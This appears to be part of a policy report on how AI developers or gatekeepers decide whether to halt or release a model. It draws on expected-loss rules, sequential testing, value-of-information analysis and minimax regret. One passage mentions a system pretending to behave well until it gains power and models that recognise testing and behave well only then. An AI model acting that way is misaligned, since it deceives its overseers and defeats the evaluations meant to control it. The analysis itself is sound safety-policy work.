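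In a version of the model that discounts future years of life at 3%, the eight-month wait in the table becomes 2.6 years, and the recommendation at 50% risk with no safety progress changes from launching immediately to never launching. The waits become shorter if life after a successful launch would also be much better. In a more elaborate version, safety research speeds up once the system exists because researchers can study it directly. For a system that is available now, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* then recommends launching at once if the risk is 1%, after about four months if it is 5%, and after 1.3 years if it is 20%. Bostrom's summary of the advice, "swift to harbor, slow to berth", means building the system quickly and then taking more time before launching it.

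He also adds safety tests. The initial risk may be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely, and a system with a 20% risk fails a test 20% of the time. The best policy is to launch early after repeated passes and wait after failures. Testing lengthened the average wait from 3.9 to 5.1 years in one scenario and shortened it from 6.3 to 4.2 years in another. It raised expected utility in all eight scenarios, though never by more than 3.6%.

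Critics of the delay argument reply that benefits delayed are not benefits lost. Under Bostrom's assumptions, that reply fails when success would greatly extend lives, because people who die during the delay lose those extra years. Suppose a one-year halt would settle for certain whether the system is safe. If it is safe, the halt means an average loss of 33.6 years of life per person, because about 2.5% of people die during the year and each loses some 1,400 years. A wrong release loses 40 years per person, so L is 1.2 and launching at once is better whenever the risk is below about 46%. If success would add only 20 years to a life, the same halt loses half a year per person, L is 81, and the limit falls to 1.2%.

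The case for proceeding therefore depends mostly on the size of the benefit. An ordinary new model, slightly better than the one people already use, is much closer to the 20-year case than to the 1,400-year case, and its benefit is probably well below both. If such a release is halted, users can still get most of the benefit when the halt ends.

A halt might also never end. Bostrom worries that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, perhaps because whoever decides always prefers to wait a little longer. In the two-period example from the case for halting, an acceptable model was worth 1 in the first period and 9 in the second, and a dangerous one did harm of 100. If an acceptable model had a chance c of never being released after a halt, halting it would lose an expected 1 + 9c instead of 1. At a 5% probability of danger, releasing now would be the better choice only if c were above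 47%.

Bostrom summarises economic models of the same trade-off. In a 2024 model by Charles Jones, a planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but has a constant yearly chance of causing extinction. The best choice depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, and the planner tolerates much more risk if AI also reduces death rates. In Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2020 model, faster growth can improve long-run survival even if it temporarily raises the risk, because richer societies spend more on safety.

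Bostrom's calculation covers only people alive now. He leaves future generations to later work and says the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. In 2003 he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile for humanity as a whole if they reduced the risk of extinction. Counting future people makes D far larger, and the recommendation to launch at a 19% risk would no longer hold. The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, describes the paper as an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

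### Few models are dangerous

If dangerous models are rare, most halts are unnecessary, even when the test is fairly good. In the running example, the halt default stops every model that scores above 0, including half of the acceptable models and 98% of the dangerous ones.

| Share of models that are dangerous | Share of halts that are needless | Halting is the better default if L is above |
|---|---|---|
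| 10% | 82% | 9 |
| 1% | 98% | 99 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 999 |

At a prior of 0.1%, the gate stops about 500 acceptable models for every dangerous one. Whether that is too many depends on L. A gatekeeper whose L is 2,000 should accept 500 needless halts to catch one dangerous model. A low prior therefore supports proceeding only if it is low compared with 1/L.

A good record gives only limited support for proceeding by default. Suppose a dangerous model always does visible harm soon after release. If one model in ten were dangerous, there would be about a 4% chance of 30 releases in a row without incident. A clean run of 30 makes a prior of 10% doubtful, but it can't reliably distinguish 1% from 0.1%, and the better default differs between those two priors for any L between 99 and 999. The record is also weak evidence about the next model if that model can do things the previous 30 could not.

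Narayanan and Kapoor expect few catastrophes for a reason that does not depend on counting. They think organisations give a system power over important decisions only after it has worked reliably in less critical ones. A robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible might break traffic laws or steal, and its owner would shut it down long before anyone let it run a factory. A system might instead pretend to behave well until it had enough power to stop. Narayanan and Kapoor treat that as an engineering problem, and they expect better AI to help detect deception as well as make it possible.

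This argument is strongest for failures that show up early. It is weaker for models that can tell when they are being tested, because a dangerous one would be almost as likely as an acceptable one to behave well in low-stakes work.

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and further research could show whether it is. They do not claim that p is low. They compare the risk to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, before later measurements resolved the question. They argue that forecasters of AI risk have neither a set of similar past events nor a precise model to work from, so their estimates vary by orders of magnitude. They reject cost-benefit analysis based on such estimates.

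Without p, Kapoor and Narayanan rest the case for proceeding on the principle that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) develops the point in reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks that AI's dangers can justify keeping products off the market. The essay sets a higher bar for a restriction that acts on anticipated harm, burdens companies that did not cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. It recalls that the US government once limited exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to private messages. Courts and officials later undid those restrictions, and encryption went on to support online banking and shopping.

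The principle is a stronger objection to a government ban than to a developer's decision not to deploy its own model, since in that case nobody restricts the developer's freedom. It also does not solve the gatekeeper's problem in the middle range, where any default implies a value of L even if nobody states one.

### Harm that would happen anyway

Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that a halt would prevent much harm. Controls on nuclear weapons could work to some extent because enriched uranium is hard to obtain. They argue that AI has no such bottleneck because developers know the core techniques and rivals, especially governments, can match the most advanced models within months. They would spend the effort on resilience instead, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA and finding flaws in hospital and power-grid software.

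The argument has a simple formula. Let r be the share of the harm that would come from rivals anyway. Releasing a dangerous model leads to harm D, and halting it leads to harm rD. The halt prevents only (1 − r)D, so the loss ratio falls from L to

(1 − r)L.

In the running example with L = 100, the proceed default has the lower expected loss only if (1 − r) × 100 is below 9, which requires r to be above about 0.91. If rivals would cause half of the harm, (1 − r) × 100 is 50, and halting is still a much better default.

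The value of r depends on timing. Suppose a dangerous model would do its harm evenly over two years, and a rival would match it six months after a halt began. The halt prevents a quarter of the harm, so r is 0.75 and L is 25, which still favours halting. Releasing is the better default only if the rival catches up within about two months. A few months' lead can therefore justify a halt when L is large, though Kapoor and Narayanan regard such a lead as little protection.

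Resilience makes those months more valuable. If defenders used the six months to prepare and could then halve the harm that followed, r would fall to 0.375 and L would be about 63. Kapoor and Narayanan partly accept this, saying that evaluations before deployment could give defenders time to prepare and that restricting access to advanced systems might help in the short run.

The formula also leaves something out. Rivals replace benefits as well as harms, because users who cannot have one developer's model can often use another's. If a share q of the benefits would come from rivals, H shrinks too, and the loss ratio becomes

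L × (1 − r) / (1 − q).

When r and q are equal, they cancel and displacement changes nothing. With L = 100 and r = 0.95, the ratio is 5 if rivals would replace none of the benefits, which favours proceeding. If they would replace half, the ratio is 10, which favours halting. The displacement argument therefore works only when rivals would replace much more of the harm than of the benefits. That might be true of a weapon-builder who will search for whichever model helps, or of a government that trains its own model. It is less plausible for an ordinary new chatbot.

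A rival's model could also be more dangerous. Bostrom notes that a pause might backfire by moving work underground, to less scrupulous developers or to less cooperative countries. If the model that replaces the halted one has weaker safeguards, r can be above 1, and the halt increases the expected harm. Narayanan and Kapoor add that defenders need powerful models too. Google uses language models to help find security flaws in open-source software. D should therefore be the harm from a release minus what defenders gain from it. That gain may be large for hacking skills, but defenders gain much less from a model that mainly helps people make pathogens.

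The best-known objection is that every developer can reason the same way. Suppose two developers have equally dangerous models, and either model alone would cause the whole harm. For each developer, r is 1 if the other releases, so halting achieves nothing, and 0 if the other halts, so releasing causes all of the harm. If L = 100 and the benefits are ignored, each should release a model in the middle range only if it is more than 91% sure that the other will release. If each is 95% sure, both will release and both will have predicted correctly, even though they could have prevented all of the harm by halting together.

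Displacement is therefore an argument against a developer halting on its own. For a rule that binds several developers, r includes only the harm that would come from outside the group. Bostrom notes that a leading developer can pause on its own until a competitor catches up, although he thinks current leads are a few months at most. He also suggests that American and Chinese projects that are about equally advanced might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, with inspectors verifying compliance.

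Kapoor and Narayanan expect wider rules to become steadily more intrusive, because governments would have to license models, restrict open-weight releases and control access to hosted ones. If they are right, H should include the burden of enforcing a joint halt. The disagreement is partly factual, since it depends on how many developers a rule could cover and for how long.

### Whose gain counts

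A developer deciding whether to release a model usually knows its own gain much better than society's, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a release would bring a company 100 in revenue, of which 80 would otherwise go to rivals with similar products. If revenue is a fair guide to what users gain, a needless halt loses the company 100 but society only 20. When the right loss ratio for society is 100, the company's is therefore 20. If the company also bears only a tenth of the harm from a wrong release, its ratio falls to 2, and in the running example it will release models that society would want held back.

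Decision-makers can be too willing to risk a catastrophe even when it might kill them. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) finds that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept an even higher risk. Bostrom similarly finds that an earlier launch is better for people who are old or ill than for those who are young and healthy.

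Supporters of proceeding can answer that markets punish carelessness. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that Waymo deployed its self-driving cars cautiously and did well, while Cruise lost its licence after expanding more aggressively and fell behind. They concede that social media turned out differently. After a car crash it is fairly clear whose product failed, but researchers still argue over what recommendation algorithms have done to society. They also note that unsafe competition has been common, from steamboats to meatpacking, wherever companies could pass the costs to others, and that regulation ended it by making companies pay. A developer whose model was one of many sources of help to an attacker would be hard to hold responsible, so the market would give it little reason to count D in full.

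Montazerhodjat and Lo avoid this problem by measuring the harm from both errors in terms of health, not the manufacturer's profits. They also propose that the FDA ask a board of patients, doctors, companies and policymakers to estimate how much harm each error does, since a patient dying of pancreatic cancer and a company facing lawsuits will weigh the errors differently. FDA officials would still make the decision, making it harder for any one group to manipulate the numbers.

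## The case for letting the value of another test decide

A halt default and a proceed default both assume that testing is over and the result is still ambiguous. Many statisticians would first ask whether to test further. The gatekeeper should run another test if it could change the decision and would, on average, prevent enough harm from wrong decisions to justify the expense and delay. Otherwise, the gatekeeper should decide now on the evidence available.

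Factory inspectors worked this way long before AI evaluations. Armitage's encyclopedia article *Sequential Analysis* traces the method to a 1929 scheme by Dodge and Romig for checking batches of goods. An inspector drew one sample from every batch and a second only if the first was inconclusive, so clearly good and clearly bad batches took little sampling to judge.

### Stopping when the evidence is clear

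The general theory came out of a complaint about wasted ammunition, as QuantEcon's online lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman* recounts. During the Second World War, the US Navy compared shell designs by firing a fixed number of rounds, perhaps a thousand, and counting which design did better. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that an experienced officer could often see the answer after a few hundred. The economists Milton Friedman and Allen Wallis couldn't fully solve the problem and passed it to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the method now known as the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945).

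At a deployment gate, the evaluator would keep a running likelihood ratio that starts at 1, and multiply it by the likelihood ratio of each new test score. The evaluator keeps testing until the running ratio reaches either an upper boundary, where the gatekeeper halts the model, or a lower boundary, where the gatekeeper releases it.

Let α be the chance that the gate halts an acceptable model, and β the chance that it releases a dangerous one. Wald's boundaries are

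upper boundary = (1 − β) / α

lower boundary = β / (1 − α).

Every run of tests that ends in a halt has a likelihood ratio of at least A, the upper boundary, so a dangerous model must produce such runs at least A times as often as an acceptable one. Dangerous models are halted with probability 1 − β and acceptable ones with probability α, so 1 − β is at least A × α. Wald treats the two sides as equal, which is nearly right when each test changes the ratio only a little. The same argument applied to releases gives the lower boundary.

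Suppose the gatekeeper will accept a 1% chance of releasing a dangerous model and a 5% chance of halting an acceptable one. The upper boundary is then 0.99 / 0.05 = 19.8 and the lower boundary is 0.01 / 0.95 = 1/95, so the evidence for release has to be almost five times as strong as the evidence for a halt.

In the running example, a score of x multiplies the ratio by exp(2x − 2). A model that scores 1.4 on its first test has a ratio of 2.2, which is not enough to decide whether to release it. If it then scores 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, the ratio falls to 0.55, then 0.050, then 0.008. The last ratio is below 1/95, so the gatekeeper releases the model after four tests.

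A model needs only one test if its first score is above 2.49, which leads to a halt, or below −1.28, which leads to release. About 31% of dangerous models are halted after the first test, and about 10% of acceptable ones are released.

The savings are larger if the evaluator can split each test into many small independent parts and check the ratio after each part. A full test changes the logarithm of the ratio by 2 on average, downward for an acceptable model and upward for a dangerous one. Wald's approximation then gives the average amount of testing for an acceptable model as

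(0.95 × ln 95 − 0.05 × ln 19.8) / 2 = 2.1 full tests,

and the same calculation for a dangerous model gives 1.5. A plan that fixed the amount of testing in advance would need 3.9 full tests to achieve the same two error rates.

Lehmann (2012), in *Selected Works of E. L. Lehmann*, gives exact figures for telling a 5% success rate from a 17% one, with target error rates of 5% and 10%. Wald's test needs 30 to 31 trials on average, compared with 57 for a plan that fixes the number in advance, and its actual error rates are 3.1% and 9.9%. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average, whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

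That proof covers exactly two possibilities, while real models vary continuously. A model halfway between the two groups in the running example would need 3.4 full tests on average, because its scores push the ratio in neither direction. Lehmann also reports a case with very strict error rates where a borderline subject takes 170 trials on average, compared with 160 under a fixed plan. Armitage adds that individual runs can be very long. A gate with a launch date needs a maximum number of tests, and if the ratio is still between the boundaries at that maximum, the gatekeeper again faces the choice between halting and releasing.

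The method also assumes independent errors, since otherwise the evaluator cannot simply multiply the ratios. Kaur warns that a hundred probes count as one trial if an expert adapts each one to the model's last reply.

### Early stopping in AI evaluations

AI evaluators have begun to stop tests early, although for a different reason. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that evaluators usually run every question the same number of times, even after the estimate has become precise. The paper introduces a program called optstop that stops testing once a 97% credible interval, a range that contains the true score with 97% probability, is narrower than a chosen width. The program can also stop if the interval is still wide but is no longer shrinking.

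Pilditch tried the program in nine settings, combining three kinds of score with three levels of performance. Each evaluation had about 200 questions with ten attempts at each, and the chosen width was 5 percentage points. The evaluator ran every planned trial and noted where the program would have stopped. The program would have saved between 57% and 97% of the trials, and 81% on average. On a scale from 0 to 1, scores from the shortened runs differed from the full ones by 0.006 on average and by at most 0.022.

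Such savings matter at a gate because evaluators could spend the time on results that are still uncertain. However, the program stops when an estimate is precise, whether or not the decision is clear. Suppose a developer halts any model that succeeds at a dangerous task more than half the time. An estimated success rate of 83% is clearly over the limit even with a margin of error of 10 points. Reducing that margin to 2.5 points would take about sixteen times as many trials and would not change the decision. If the estimate is 49%, the program may stop at a margin of 2.5 points even though the true rate could be on either side of the limit.

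Early stopping is riskiest when successes are rare. A model that succeeds at a dangerous task once in 200 attempts can look like one that never succeeds. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, Pilditch's program therefore treats the interval as five times wider than it is, so that testing continues longer. The nine settings did not trigger this safeguard, because the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, and Pilditch examined the safeguard separately.

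### What one more test is worth

Wald's boundaries depend on the error rates a gatekeeper will tolerate, not on the prior or the loss ratio. Value-of-information analysis, which health economists use widely, calculates from the stakes whether a test is worth running. *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* distinguishes the expected value of perfect information (the expected benefit of removing all uncertainty) from the expected value of sample information (the expected benefit of collecting a particular set of data, such as the result of one more test).

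No test can be worth more than the smaller of pD and (1 − p)H. This is the expected loss from the better decision without the test, and perfect information would remove all of it.

The value of a single test is how much it lowers the expected loss of the best decision. The running example gives the following figures, in units of H.

| L | Expected loss with no test (= value of perfect information) | Expected loss with one test | Value of the test |
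|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.04 |

The test is most useful at L = 9, where a gatekeeper with no test result is indifferent between halting and releasing, so almost any score would settle the decision. At L = 1, the gatekeeper would release an untested model, and only a score above 2.10 would change that. At L = 1,000, the gatekeeper would halt an untested model and would release it only if it scored below −1.36, as only about 9% of acceptable models do.

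The same calculation applies after the first result. At L = 9, the value of a second test depends on the first score.

| First score | Probability of danger | Better decision now | Value of a second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.2% | Release | 0.002 |
| 0 | 1.5% | Release | 0.04 |
| 1 | 10% | Either | 0.61 |
| 2 | 45% | Halt | 0.18 |
| 3 | 86% | Halt | 0.01 |

If the price and delay of a second test together amount to a loss of 0.10, the test is worth running when the first score is between about 0.3 and 2.3. Those scores correspond to probabilities of danger between 2.6% and 59%. About 40% of models would take the second test, and the rest would be approved or halted after the first.

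Lehmann's version of Wald's test extends this to any number of tests. It assigns a loss to each of the two errors and a cost to each test, and the best policy then has two limits on the probability of danger. The gatekeeper releases below the lower limit, halts above the upper one and tests in between. The limits don't change as testing goes on, because money already spent cannot be recovered and should not affect the next decision. If tests are expensive enough, the two limits meet at 1/(1 + L), the limit for a gatekeeper who has to decide at once.

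Valuing one test at a time can be misleading when the stakes are very unequal. At L = 1,000, one test is worth only 0.04, so a gatekeeper would decline it if it cost 0.05. Nine independent tests would together be worth 0.88 and cost 0.45. The first test is worth little alone because it rarely changes the decision, but the nine results together often do. Armitage describes a rule that stops testing as soon as the next observation costs more than its expected gain, and here that rule would wrongly reject the first test. A gatekeeper with a large L should value a whole programme of tests before concluding that testing isn't worthwhile.

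### Agreeing to test without agreeing on the stakes

Value-of-information analysis needs p, L and the likelihoods, which are the same inputs people dispute at a gate. Armitage objected to decision theory in general on similar grounds, arguing that specifying the prior probabilities and losses "may be prohibitively difficult in most scientific investigations".

The decision to test, however, is less sensitive to the loss ratio than the decision to release. Suppose, as before, that defensible loss ratios run from about 1.2 to 66.5. Before any test, someone at the low end would release the model and someone at the high end would halt it. One test is worth 0.04 at the low end, 0.30 at the high end and more at most values in between. If it costs less than 0.04, everyone in this range should want to run it.

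More testing also leaves fewer models in dispute. In the running example, 48% of acceptable models fall in the middle range after one test, 22% after two independent tests, and 6% after four. The percentages are the same for dangerous models. The committee's members would still disagree about L, but they would recommend the same action for most models. This is the best argument for testing over either default, but it applies only to the part of the error that more testing can reduce.

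### Gates with a formal middle zone

Some decision procedures give the middle range its own outcome. In 1970, the computer scientist C. K. Chow described a classifier with a "reject option", which let it decline to classify a doubtful case, such as a smudged letter, and pass it to a person. Chow's rule rejects a case when the probability of error exceeds the loss from rejection divided by the loss from an error.

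With unequal losses, let R be the loss from referring a model to an expert panel that is always right. The gatekeeper should release the model if P × D is less than R, halt it if (1 − P) × H is less than R, and refer it otherwise. At L = 9 and R = 0.10, the gatekeeper releases below a 1.1% probability of danger, halts above 90% and refers everything else. This referral zone is much wider than the 2.6% to 59% zone for a second test with the same loss, because the panel, unlike the noisy test, is always right. At L = 9, referral is never worthwhile if R is above 0.9.

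Drug developers use a similar scheme after early trials. *Model-based Drug Development* (Lalonde et al., 2007) compares a drug's estimated effect with two values: the smallest effect that would make the drug worth pursuing and the effect the company hopes for. The decision is "go" if the larger value is still plausible and the company can be confident that the drug's effect exceeds the smaller one, "stop" if the larger value looks unlikely, and "consider" otherwise.

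An AI gate could use the same design. Suppose evaluators give a model 50 independent attempts at a dangerous task. The developer considers a 2% success rate tolerable and a 10% rate intolerable, and wants 95% confidence before acting. With zero or one success, the developer can rule out 10% and release the model. With four or more, it can rule out 2% and halt. Two or three successes fall in the middle zone. The 95% confidence levels take the place of L here, since they determine how readily the gate makes each error, but nobody has derived them from the size of the losses.

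Mansouri and Arai (2026) come closest to testing such a design on data in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*. They ask whether a benchmark result determines the action it is supposed to justify. If two candidates have the same result but need different actions, the benchmark is incomplete for that decision, and rescoring the result cannot fix this. Their procedure, certify-then-acquire, acts at once when nearly all past candidates with the same evidence needed the same action, and otherwise collects the missing measurement.

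The data come from materials science and toxicology and include no AI deployment decisions. One task was to predict an electronic property of materials from their formation energy, and the other was to predict chemicals' results in one toxicity assay from their results in seven others.

| | Materials | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions, benchmark result only | 20.3% | 1.19% |
| Wrong decisions, certify-then-acquire | 0.128% | 0.027% |
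| Candidates decided without a new measurement | 2.46% | 0.66% |
| Procedure worthwhile if a measurement costs less than | 20.7% of a wrong decision | 1.18% of a wrong decision |

The low error rates come mostly from measuring nearly everything. The break-even price in the last row is roughly the number of wrong decisions each extra measurement prevents, so it also shows the value of testing. For chemicals, where the existing tests led to few errors, extra measurement was worthwhile only at a very low price. The new measurement also gave the true answer, which no evaluation can do for a dangerous AI model. A gate using the same procedure would therefore gain less from each test and would still make errors on the cases it had tested further.

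Another of their results carries over more easily. In a separate trial on the materials data, a measurement chosen for its ability to settle the decision resolved 72.0% of cases. A measurement chosen because it resembled the original benchmark, or because its outcome was the most uncertain, resolved 15.1%. Evaluators with an ambiguous result may therefore learn more from a different kind of test than from repeating the same one.

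### Two separate decisions

Health economists have argued for decades about whether an inconclusive result is a reason to withhold a treatment. Claxton (1999), in *The irrelevance of inference*, argued that a health service should adopt whichever treatment has the higher expected net benefit, even if the difference is not statistically significant. In his view, uncertainty about the difference matters only to a separate decision, whether to pay for more research, and waiting for significance gives up health benefits for the sake of an arbitrary convention.

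At a deployment gate with L = 9, a model that scores 0.9 has an 8.3% probability of being dangerous. Releasing it has an expected loss of 0.75 and halting it an expected loss of 0.92, so releasing it is better for now. Another test is worth 0.49, so more testing is probably worthwhile too. A gatekeeper who follows Claxton would release the model and keep testing it.

That advice assumes that releasing the model now leaves the later decision open. In health technology assessment (HTA), Eckermann and Willan's *Expected value of information and decision making in HTA* (2007) sets out three options for a treatment that looks beneficial on uncertain evidence: adopt it without further research, adopt it and run a trial, or delay adoption and run a trial. Their follow-up, *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008), shows that the option value of waiting for a trial can be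 calculated as the expected value of the sample information. If adoption is irreversible, delay is better than adopting without a trial when that value exceeds the cost of the trial, including the benefit that patients miss while they wait.

If adoption is reversible, adopting and running a trial can be the best option, but any loss from reversal makes the trial less valuable. Suppose a gatekeeper with L = 5 and a 10% prior probability of danger releases a model and then runs one test. If withdrawing the model adds no loss, the test is worth 0.29, and the gatekeeper withdraws 16% of models. If withdrawal adds a loss of 1, the same as a needless halt, the gatekeeper should withdraw only when the probability of danger is above 33%, up from 17%. The gatekeeper then withdraws 10% of models, and the value of the test falls to 0.17. Eckermann and Willan identify the same two effects, a lower chance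 that reversal is the best choice and a smaller gain when it is.

Withdrawing a model is expensive once customers have built products on it, so a developer may respond less strongly to a bad test result after release than it would have before. A plan to release a model and keep testing it is therefore useful only to the extent that the developer is willing to act on the results.

### What to do while the test runs

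Until the next result arrives, a default still determines whether the model is in use, and the expected-loss rule can set that default. Let h be the harm that a dangerous model does in each week of use, and b the benefit that an acceptable model brings in each week. If the test takes w weeks, leaving the model in use has an expected loss of P × h × w, and holding it back has an expected loss of (1 − P) × b × w. The number of weeks cancels, so the gatekeeper should hold the model back during the test if

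P × h > (1 − P) × b.

In the running example, with P = 10%, this means holding the model back if its weekly harm would be more than nine times its weekly benefit. If a first test gives a score of 2 and raises P to 45%, the threshold falls to 1.2 times the benefit. The rule has the same form as the expected-loss rule for a final decision, but it covers only what would happen during the test.

Wrongly keeping a model deployed or withdrawn during a test can lose more than the test gains. Suppose a model will be useful for 26 weeks before a better one replaces it, and a test takes six weeks. Harm and benefit build up evenly, and withdrawing the model stops the harm. The table shows the expected loss over the 26 weeks, excluding the cost of running the test.

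| L | Best decision now, no test | Test, model held back meanwhile | Test, model in use meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 2.82 |

At L = 1, the test is useful if the model stays in use, but holding the model back during the test is worse than not testing at all. At L = 100, the test is useful only if the gatekeeper holds the model back while it runs. In both cases, whether to hold the model back matters more than whether to run the test.

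The table also shows that a test is worth less when its result takes time to arrive. At L = 9, the test reduces the expected loss by 0.47 instead of 0.61, because its result improves only the last 20 weeks. *Time and expected value of sample information wait for no patient* similarly finds that properly accounting for time lowers the value of a medical trial, increases the loss from delaying treatment to run it, and more often makes a smaller trial, or none, the better choice. A slow test of an AI model loses value quickly because these models have short useful lives.

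The weekly rule fails when harm continues after withdrawal. A developer that publishes an open-weight model during the test has already made the final decision, and all of D counts against releasing it. With the same 26 weeks and six-week test, the value of L above which holding the model back for testing is better than publishing it falls from 9 to about 3.3.

Other fields have settled, by law or habit, what happens while testing continues. A new drug in the "consider" zone stays off the market while its maker runs another trial. Chemicals already in use often stay in use, so people go on being exposed while scientists test them. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs* compares methods of toxicity testing by their uncertainty, duration and cost. When a decision-maker is too uncertain to act, the framework counts the harm to health from continued exposure, so a slow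 test can do worse than a quicker, less accurate one.

The interim state also affects how long the test takes. A developer that loses money every week its model is held back has a reason to finish quickly, while one that keeps earning money from the model has little reason to hurry, especially if it runs the test itself and expects bad news. If a six-week test ends up lasting for the model's whole useful life, the interim state is in effect the final decision.

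## The case for fixing the rule before the results arrive

An expected-loss calculation needs a prior and a loss ratio, and somebody has to supply them at every gate. People who want to fix the rule in advance distrust that step because the probabilities may be too uncertain to use, and because the developer, which usually produces the evidence, profits when its model passes. A rule that the gatekeeper writes before the results arrive can work without a prior. It can also change which models developers submit.

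### Choosing without a prior

Minimax regret is the best-known rule for choosing without probabilities. *Adaptive Partial Drug Approval* (Manski, 2007) credits it to the statistician Leonard Savage, who suggested it in 1951. The regret of an action is the gap between its outcome and the best outcome the decision-maker could have achieved with full knowledge. The decision-maker picks the action whose largest possible regret is smallest.

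The largest regret from releasing a model is D, if the model is dangerous, and the largest regret from halting it is H, if the model is acceptable. A gatekeeper who has to do one or the other should therefore halt by default whenever D exceeds H (L > 1), however small the prior probability that the model is dangerous.

The answer changes if the gatekeeper can release the model to a fraction f of its users. Suppose harm and benefit both grow in proportion to f. The regret is then fD for a dangerous model and (1 − f)H for an acceptable one. A larger f raises one and lowers the other, so the largest regret is smallest where the two are equal:

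f = H / (D + H) = 1 / (1 + L).

The fraction 1/(1 + L) is 50% at L = 1, 10% at L = 9 and about 1% at L = 100. Here it is the share of users who get the model, whatever the probability of danger, whereas in the expected-loss rule it was the highest tolerable probability of danger.

Dividing the release helps most when the two errors are about equally bad. At L = 1, it cuts the largest regret from 1 to 0.5, in units of H. At L = 100, the largest regret falls only from 1 to 0.99, so a 1% release is hardly better than a complete halt.

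Manski illustrates the case for dividing patients between treatments with an imaginary epidemic. One treatment saves everybody who takes it and the other saves nobody, but the planner does not know which is which. A planner who follows minimax regret gives each treatment to half of the patients, so half are certain to survive. A planner who maximises expected survival gives everybody the treatment that seems more likely to work, and may lose them all. Manski objects that the second planner, by assigning a probability, claims knowledge that the planner may not have.

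A gatekeeper who applies minimax regret after seeing an ambiguous score ignores the score, because the model could still be either acceptable or dangerous. The gatekeeper can avoid this by choosing the cutoff before the test to minimize the largest expected regret. In the running example at L = 100, that cutoff is −0.47. With it, the gatekeeper halts 68% of acceptable models and releases 0.68% of dangerous ones, so the expected loss is 0.68 for either kind of model. The table compares this cutoff with the best cutoffs for two priors, one of which may be wrong.

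| True share of dangerous models | Cutoff for a 1% prior | Cutoff for a 10% prior | Minimax-regret cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.32 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| 10% | 1.72 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| 50% | 7.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |

The minimax-regret cutoff protects against a bad prior. If a gatekeeper assumes that 1% of models are dangerous but the true share is 10%, the expected loss is 1.72 per model, compared with 0.68 under minimax regret. But if the 1% figure is right, minimax regret more than doubles the expected loss. It also does not avoid priors entirely, since a gatekeeper who assumed that about 16% of models are dangerous would choose the same cutoff.

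Minimax regret is less helpful when no amount of data can settle the question. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2023) shows that if the ambiguity is severe enough, infinitely many rules minimise the largest regret, and all of them sometimes choose at random. A rule that ignores all the data can satisfy the related maximin criterion, which maximises the worst outcome. A gatekeeper whose tests measure something other than real behaviour could face the same difficulty.

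### Partial approval, and harm that does not divide

Manski turned minimax regret into a proposal for the FDA. At present, a new drug goes to a few trial patients before approval, and afterwards to anyone whose doctor prescribes it. Manski would lengthen the final trials until they measured what patients care about, such as heart attacks instead of cholesterol. Meanwhile, the FDA would grant temporary licences that cap sales, and revise the cap as results came in, perhaps every year. It would derive the cap from this formula:

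share of patients = (best − current) / (best − worst).

Here "current" is the average outcome under the existing treatment, and "best" and "worst" are the highest and lowest averages the new drug could still turn out to have. Setting best to H, current to 0 and worst to −D gives H / (D + H) again.

In one of Manski's examples, patients on the existing treatment live for an average of 3.5 of the next five years. Nothing is known about the new drug, so its average could be anywhere from 0 to 5 years, and 30% of patients receive it. After a year, 10% of the patients on the new drug have died, which narrows the range to between 0.9 and 4.5 years and lowers the share to 28%. Over the next three years the share rises to 35%, 50% and 98%, and it reaches 100% once the five-year average of 4.3 is known.

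In another of the examples, the hedge keeps an inferior treatment in use for years. A $5,000 treatment for a chronic disease turns out to be slightly worse than no treatment, by about $2,100 per patient when a healthy year of life is valued at $10,000. The formula still assigns it to between 59% and 74% of patients for the first 15 years, and stops only in year 18.

The blog Healthcare Economist objects that if a drug works, it is hard to justify limiting its sale, and if it may do harm, there is no reason to sell it. That argument holds only if the regulator already knows which is true. The blog's other objection, that longer trials would make drug development even more expensive, is harder to answer.

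For AI, the weak point is the assumption that harm grows in proportion to the size of the release. This is reasonable for most drugs, because a pill mainly affects the person who takes it, but a dangerous model could do nearly all of its harm through one user. Suppose a full release would reach 500 would-be attackers, each with a 1% chance of success, and a single success would cause the whole catastrophe. A full release would then have a 99.3% chance of causing the catastrophe. A 1% release would reach five attackers and have a 4.9% chance, so 1% of the users would account for about 5% of the expected harm. At L = 100, the largest regret from the 1% release is 4.9, compared with 1 for a halt. The best fraction to release falls to 0.2%, which is practically a halt.

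The assumption fails completely if releasing the model to anyone lets a thief copy its parameters. The regret for a dangerous model is then D at any fraction above zero, and the gatekeeper again halts whenever D exceeds H. Releasing to vetted customers instead of a random sample of users lowers the regret, because fewer of them are attackers. Safeguards that removed 90% of the harm made limited release attractive under the expected-loss rule, but at L = 100 the remaining 10% is still a regret of 10. At that L, limited release has lower maximum regret than a halt only if the limits remove more than 99% of the harm. Staged release may also help the gatekeeper learn about the model, a benefit that minimax regret for a single decision does not count.

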